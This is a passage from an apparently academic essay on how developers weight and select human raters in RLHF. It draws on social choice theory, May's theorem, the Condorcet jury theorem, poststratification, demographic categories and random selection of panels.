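for every reordering $s$ of the voters. This looks just like the definition of exchangeability, with a decision rule $f$ in place of the probability $p$. But $p$ describes what a modeller expects people to say, and $f$ determines what happens once they have said it.

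May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies anonymity and three further conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the rule must also handle every combination of votes, treat the two options alike, and respond to changes of mind, so that one switched vote breaks a tie. In the proof, anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If an even split produced a winner, reversing every vote would have to make the other option win, because the rule treats the options alike. But the result could not change, because the numbers would be the same. An even split must therefore be a tie, and any extra vote breaks it.

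Neither exchangeability nor anonymity implies the other, and a developer can combine them in all four ways:

| | Everyone in the target population counts equally | Some people count more |
|---|---|---|
| **One exchangeable prior for all raters** | The developer draws raters at random from all users and averages their estimated opinions | The developer makes the same estimates but counts paying subscribers twice |
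| **Priors that differ between groups** | The developer estimates each group's opinion and weights it by the group's share of the population | The developer expects nurses and lay raters to judge medical answers differently, and gives nurses more votes |

The developer may want to please paying customers even after finding that subscribing doesn't predict a person's judgments, so the extra weight given to subscribers is unrelated to inference.

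Poststratification, in the lower left cell, gives up exchangeability among raters to count each member of the population once. Suppose the 100 raters in the harm-rating example, 80 from the lenient majority and 20 from the strict minority, represent a target population of a million people, half from each group. Each lenient rater stands for 6,250 people and each strict rater for 25,000. Swapping the scores of two raters from different groups would change the result, so the rule isn't anonymous among the raters, though it is anonymous among the million people they represent. If the developer weighted the raters equally, each member of the population's lenient half would have four times as much influence as each member of its strict half.

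A rule can satisfy anonymity and still give some raters no influence. The Dawid–Skene model calculates reliability weights from raters' records, so its result stays the same if two raters swap their complete records. But it can give zero weight to a rater who consistently disagrees with the others.

There are respectable reasons to count people unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that total utility is highest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. They define a stake as the difference in the voter's utility between the preferred outcome and the other one. In the Pell Grant example, each low-income student's vote would count ten times as much as anyone else's, so the aid information would win.

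Attaching the extra weight to a record of each student's income breaks anonymity. The developer could instead ask everyone how much the choice matters to them and add up the answers, which preserves anonymity because swapping two people's answers would change nothing. But people can exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, this rater moves the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would stay at 6, but a median takes little account of how strongly people feel.

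### What raters are for

Conitzer and colleagues point out that developers might have reason to violate anonymity, since some raters have more experience and some merely follow others. They leave open whether democratic norms apply to AI feedback at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, suggests that the answer depends on what raters are there to do. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about something, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, and these need different treatment. Coyne discusses recruitment and disagreement for each role, and from these we can work out when raters are interchangeable:

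| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | Can the developer treat raters as interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Somebody has misread the designers | Yes, unless checks show that some are more accurate |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is wrong | Only if nobody knows who is better informed |
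| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Throughout a random sample, otherwise only within groups |
| Authority | A random or representative panel | The panel is divided | As voters, yes, even if their votes are predictable |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with the researchers' labels, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Raters in this role have no claim to an equal say, since the designers can overrule them at any time. If one rater matches the designers' labels 95% of the time and another 80%, the developer should weight them differently, because the only reason for equal weights is convenience.

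When votes are evidence about a fact, the classic argument for counting them equally is Condorcet's jury theorem. It assumes that all jurors have the same chance $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that they err independently. With $p=0.6$, a majority of 11 jurors is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. With $p=0.4$, these figures fall to 25% and 2%. If the two possible answers are also equally likely in advance, no other rule is more reliable than a simple majority. The theorem therefore supports equal weights only when no juror is known to be more reliable than another.

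Diversity can also matter for factual questions. Coyne cites the view that people in a particular situation may notice harms that outsiders miss. This is a reason to recruit raters from a wide range of groups, though not necessarily in proportion to each group's size.

When a developer uses raters as evidence of a community's views, the goal is to estimate an average that counts each member of the community once. The developer should choose rater weights that help estimate that average. Coyne warns against testing such raters by how well they agree with one another, because a divided community should produce divided ratings.

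Authority works differently because the developer defers to raters for who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne proposes that the raters must be a random or representative selection from the public, and that the designers must agree to be bound by them, much as a government can set up an independent agency. He calls such a panel a "mini-legislature". Legislators are not exchangeable for the purpose of forecasting, since anyone who knows their parties can predict most of their votes, but their votes should still count equally. Exchangeability matters for such a panel only when the developer uses its verdicts to infer what other people think.

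Few raters today hold authority in this sense. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators with judges, who also have to decide which principle prevails when two conflict. But judges work within a system of precedent and review, while an annotator clicks on an answer without giving reasons, and a trained model can repeat that choice in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues studied two safety datasets and concluded that annotators frequently used this discretion arbitrarily. That conclusion depends partly on the principles the researchers judged annotators by, which a rater with real authority might be entitled to reject. Still, it is hard to see how raters can legislate if nobody has told them they are doing it.

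Coyne also argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers destroys the independence that would give the panel its authority. A company that did this and then told the public that representative raters had decided would be passing off its own choices as theirs. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to obey a jury's verdict, for example, both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors are ordinary citizens chosen by lot.

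### Three test questions

Suppose five raters check whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine. One is a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, and the others are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, a simple majority is right 80% of the time. Weighting the votes by reliability lets the pharmacist outvote the other four combined, which raises accuracy to 95%. Equal votes would make the chatbot less safe and give the four lay raters nothing they could reasonably want. But if the developer didn't know which rater was the pharmacist, a simple majority would be the best available guide.

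Suppose the question is whether it is offensive for a chatbot to repeat a swear word from a popular song. Coyne treats this as a question about community standards. Say 40% of people under 35 and 80% of older people find it offensive, and half the community is under 35 but 80% of the raters are. With equal weights, 48% of raters call it offensive, compared with 60% of the community, so treating the raters as interchangeable reverses the majority. No rater is mistaken here, and none has the pharmacist's claim to extra weight. Coyne adds that the reward model should learn the percentage, since replacing it with a plain "yes" would hide the 40% of the community who disagree.

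The wording of the question also matters. If the developer asks raters whether most people would find the word offensive, they are estimating other people's reactions instead of reporting their own. Some raters will estimate more accurately than others, so disagreement again means that somebody is wrong, and weighting raters by accuracy becomes appropriate.

The hardest case is a moral question on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should give an opinion when someone asks if abortion is wrong. Coyne thinks raters cannot serve as evidence here, because no independent standard settles the matter. The developer can decide for itself and take responsibility, or it can let a representative panel decide. If it uses a panel, each member should have one vote, even if the developer could predict most of the votes from the members' religions.

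We could give better moral judges more weight, as someone who believes in moral truth might suggest, only if we could identify them without relying on the disputed answers. Reliability weights can't do this because they measure agreement with the dominant opinion. The case for equal votes can also hold when there is a truth to find. Coyne would let a panel decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks a policy of refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

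Equal votes are harder to justify when the same people lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when a group votes on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another. A religious minority that makes up 20% of a panel and always votes together has much less reason to accept majority rule. Anonymity does not protect these voters, because a rule can count every vote equally and still leave them with no influence on the result.

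### Objections to demographic categories

In the swear word example, the developer needed to know the raters' ages. Many people object to using such information, partly because recorded characteristics usually predict individual judgments poorly.

Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model conditioned on a group label may stereotype the group by exaggerating how much it differs from others. They recommend testing the model on questions where the groups agree. If it still produces different answers for each group, it has learned a stereotype. They think demographic attributes are most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a system serves it, and least defensible for inferring what a member of the group must think. For developers, this suggests using group estimates to calculate averages, but relying as far as possible on a person's own judgments when representing that person.

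Privacy is another reason to treat raters equally. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) linked each participant's conversations to a detailed profile. They obtained consent, replaced names with codes and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but acknowledge that risks remain because many of the conversations are sensitive. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, so combining country of birth with age, religion and occupation could easily single someone out. Broader categories would reduce the risk but make the estimates less accurate. A developer who only needs to correct an average can often use two or three broad categories and doesn't need to publish them.

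Whoever chooses the categories also has power over the result. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, since no fixed list would suit people from so many cultures. But the researchers still chose the categories, because they had to sort the answers into broader groups by hand to analyse them. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two increases its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If three groups have equal weight, each has a third of the total, but splitting one gives its members two quarters, or half. Weighting by population share limits this problem, because a group with 20% of the population still has 20% of the weight after it is split into parts of 12% and 8%.

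These objections are weakened by the fact that ignoring the categories isn't neutral. A developer who ignores the categories still weights groups according to who happened to sign up. In the harm-rating example, this gave the lenient group a four-to-one advantage. That imbalance doesn't prove that any particular correction is right. A developer who corrects for age but not religion has also made a choice, and should be able to explain it.

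### Estimating with categories and voting without them

Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to use personal characteristics without letting them determine how much anyone's vote counts. The developer trains a model $\psi(x,f_i,y)$ to predict how a person with characteristics $f_i$ would rate answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer then makes up a list of $N$ sets of characteristics that matches the population and combines the predictions:

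$$r(x,y)=W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\dots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big).$$

If $W$ is a simple average, each of the $N$ simulated people counts once. In the harm-rating example, half of them would belong to each group, so the result would match poststratification. If the characteristics are left out, $\psi$ becomes the standard reward model again, and the mix of raters affects the result even though no one decided that it should.

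Predicting what members of a group would say answers the complaint that using categories means giving people unequal votes. If the predictions are accurate, they can be good evidence of the group's views, but they can't show that its members have authorised anything, because none of the simulated people has made a decision. Two people with the same recorded characteristics also always get the same prediction, so the objection about stereotyping remains.

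Conitzer and colleagues recommend social choice theory as a guide to who gives feedback, in what form, and how developers combine it. They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate and more acceptable to the public. Halpern and colleagues agree that the theory is useful but argue that its classical form leaves out two features of AI training. First, raters judge only a small sample of answers, unlike voters choosing among the candidates on a ballot, and the reward model has to generalise to other answers, prompts and people. Second, the developer uses the reward to train a language model, which may not keep the properties of the rule that produced the reward.

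For example, suppose 55% of raters prefer one answer, 45% prefer another, and the reward model weights them equally. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is 0.20. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often and the penalty $\tau$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by $e^{0.20/0.05}\approx55$. The trained model then gives that answer 98% of the time, so the 45% of raters who preferred the other answer see it only 2% of the time.

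Coyne makes a different criticism, that no aggregation rule can by itself correct mistakes in whom the developer recruited or what it asked them. If a company has screened out everyone who disagrees with its policy, even a flawless voting rule will combine only the opinions of those who agree. This is a good objection to adopting a voting rule and changing nothing else, but Conitzer and colleagues also discuss recruitment and the form of feedback at length.

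### Choosing raters at random

Random selection can justify equal treatment without any categories. If the developer draws raters by lot from a list of everyone in the target population, every order of the draws is equally likely. The raters' views are therefore exchangeable, as the balls in Saunders's first urn were, no matter what the people on the list are like. Random selection also supports anonymity, because everyone has the same chance of being selected and so weighting raters equally gives people equal influence on average.

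*The Role of Randomization in Inference* (Lindley, 1982) discusses experiments in which half the subjects receive a treatment, but its reasoning about lotteries also applies to recruiting raters. If a developer takes the first hundred people to reply, quick repliers may differ from others in some relevant way that nobody has thought of. A table of random numbers has no connection with any such characteristic. Lindley argues that any other selection would also do if the experimenter judged it unlikely to be connected with anything relevant, and he calls such a selection "haphazard". For a developer who wants to persuade the public, a real lottery has the advantage that outsiders can check it, whereas they would have to trust the developer's judgment that a selection was haphazard.

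A lottery can still produce a bad panel. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 30 has about a 4% chance of including none of its members. Once the developer sees that this has happened, the raters are no longer exchangeable with the population, even though they were chosen at random. Lindley recommends inspecting the draw and repeating it if it looks unsuitable. That is sensible in an experiment, but a company that could reject any panel might keep drawing until it found one it liked. Announcing the important groups in advance and drawing separately within each would be safer. This follows Lindley's advice to randomise within groups that the experimenter already recognises as different, and it reintroduces a few categories of people.

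Choosing a panel by lot may also help give it authority. Coyne cites philosophers who would choose legislators this way, and thinks the idea is more plausible for a group than for one person, since few of us would accept being ruled by one randomly chosen stranger.

In practice, many people refuse to take part. Suppose a developer sends invitations at random to a population that is half lenient and half strict, and 8% of the lenient group accept but only 2% of the strict group. The panel is then 80% lenient and 20% strict, the same split as the unrepresentative panel in the harm-rating example. Although the invitations were random, the people who accepted are not exchangeable with those who refused. Poststratification can correct for this if the groups are on record, but not if people refuse because of unrecorded views, such as a distrust of AI companies.

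Most existing data are further from the ideal. Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking crowdworkers who had signed up with Prolific. Their American and British samples were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but were still somewhat skewed. Sana and colleagues chose their panel by lottery from these same volunteers, so the lottery could balance the panel's recorded characteristics but couldn't make it a random sample of Americans.

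Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from their representative samples, let each group choose the language model it rated highest, and measured how the rest of the sample rated that model. In the American data, smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less, and all-male groups made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. But groups of 100 White participants did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, while leaving non-White people worse off. With only 21 models to choose from, this may be an accident. Still, a developer who favored representative groups only because they raise average satisfaction would have had to prefer the all-White groups here. Fairness to the people left out is a separate reason to use representative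 groups, and in this case the more important one.

Random selection also requires a list to draw from, and people disagree about who should be on it. A company might list its customers, the citizens of one country, or everyone its system affects. This choice can change how models rank. In PRISM, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and a version of Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Customers are a convenient choice, but as the Pell Grant example showed, they can be richer than the people the product is meant to help. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and suggest that others might speak for small children and animals, who can't give feedback. They also consider building separate systems for different groups, but each would still need its own list, and a national government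 may need one system for all its citizens.
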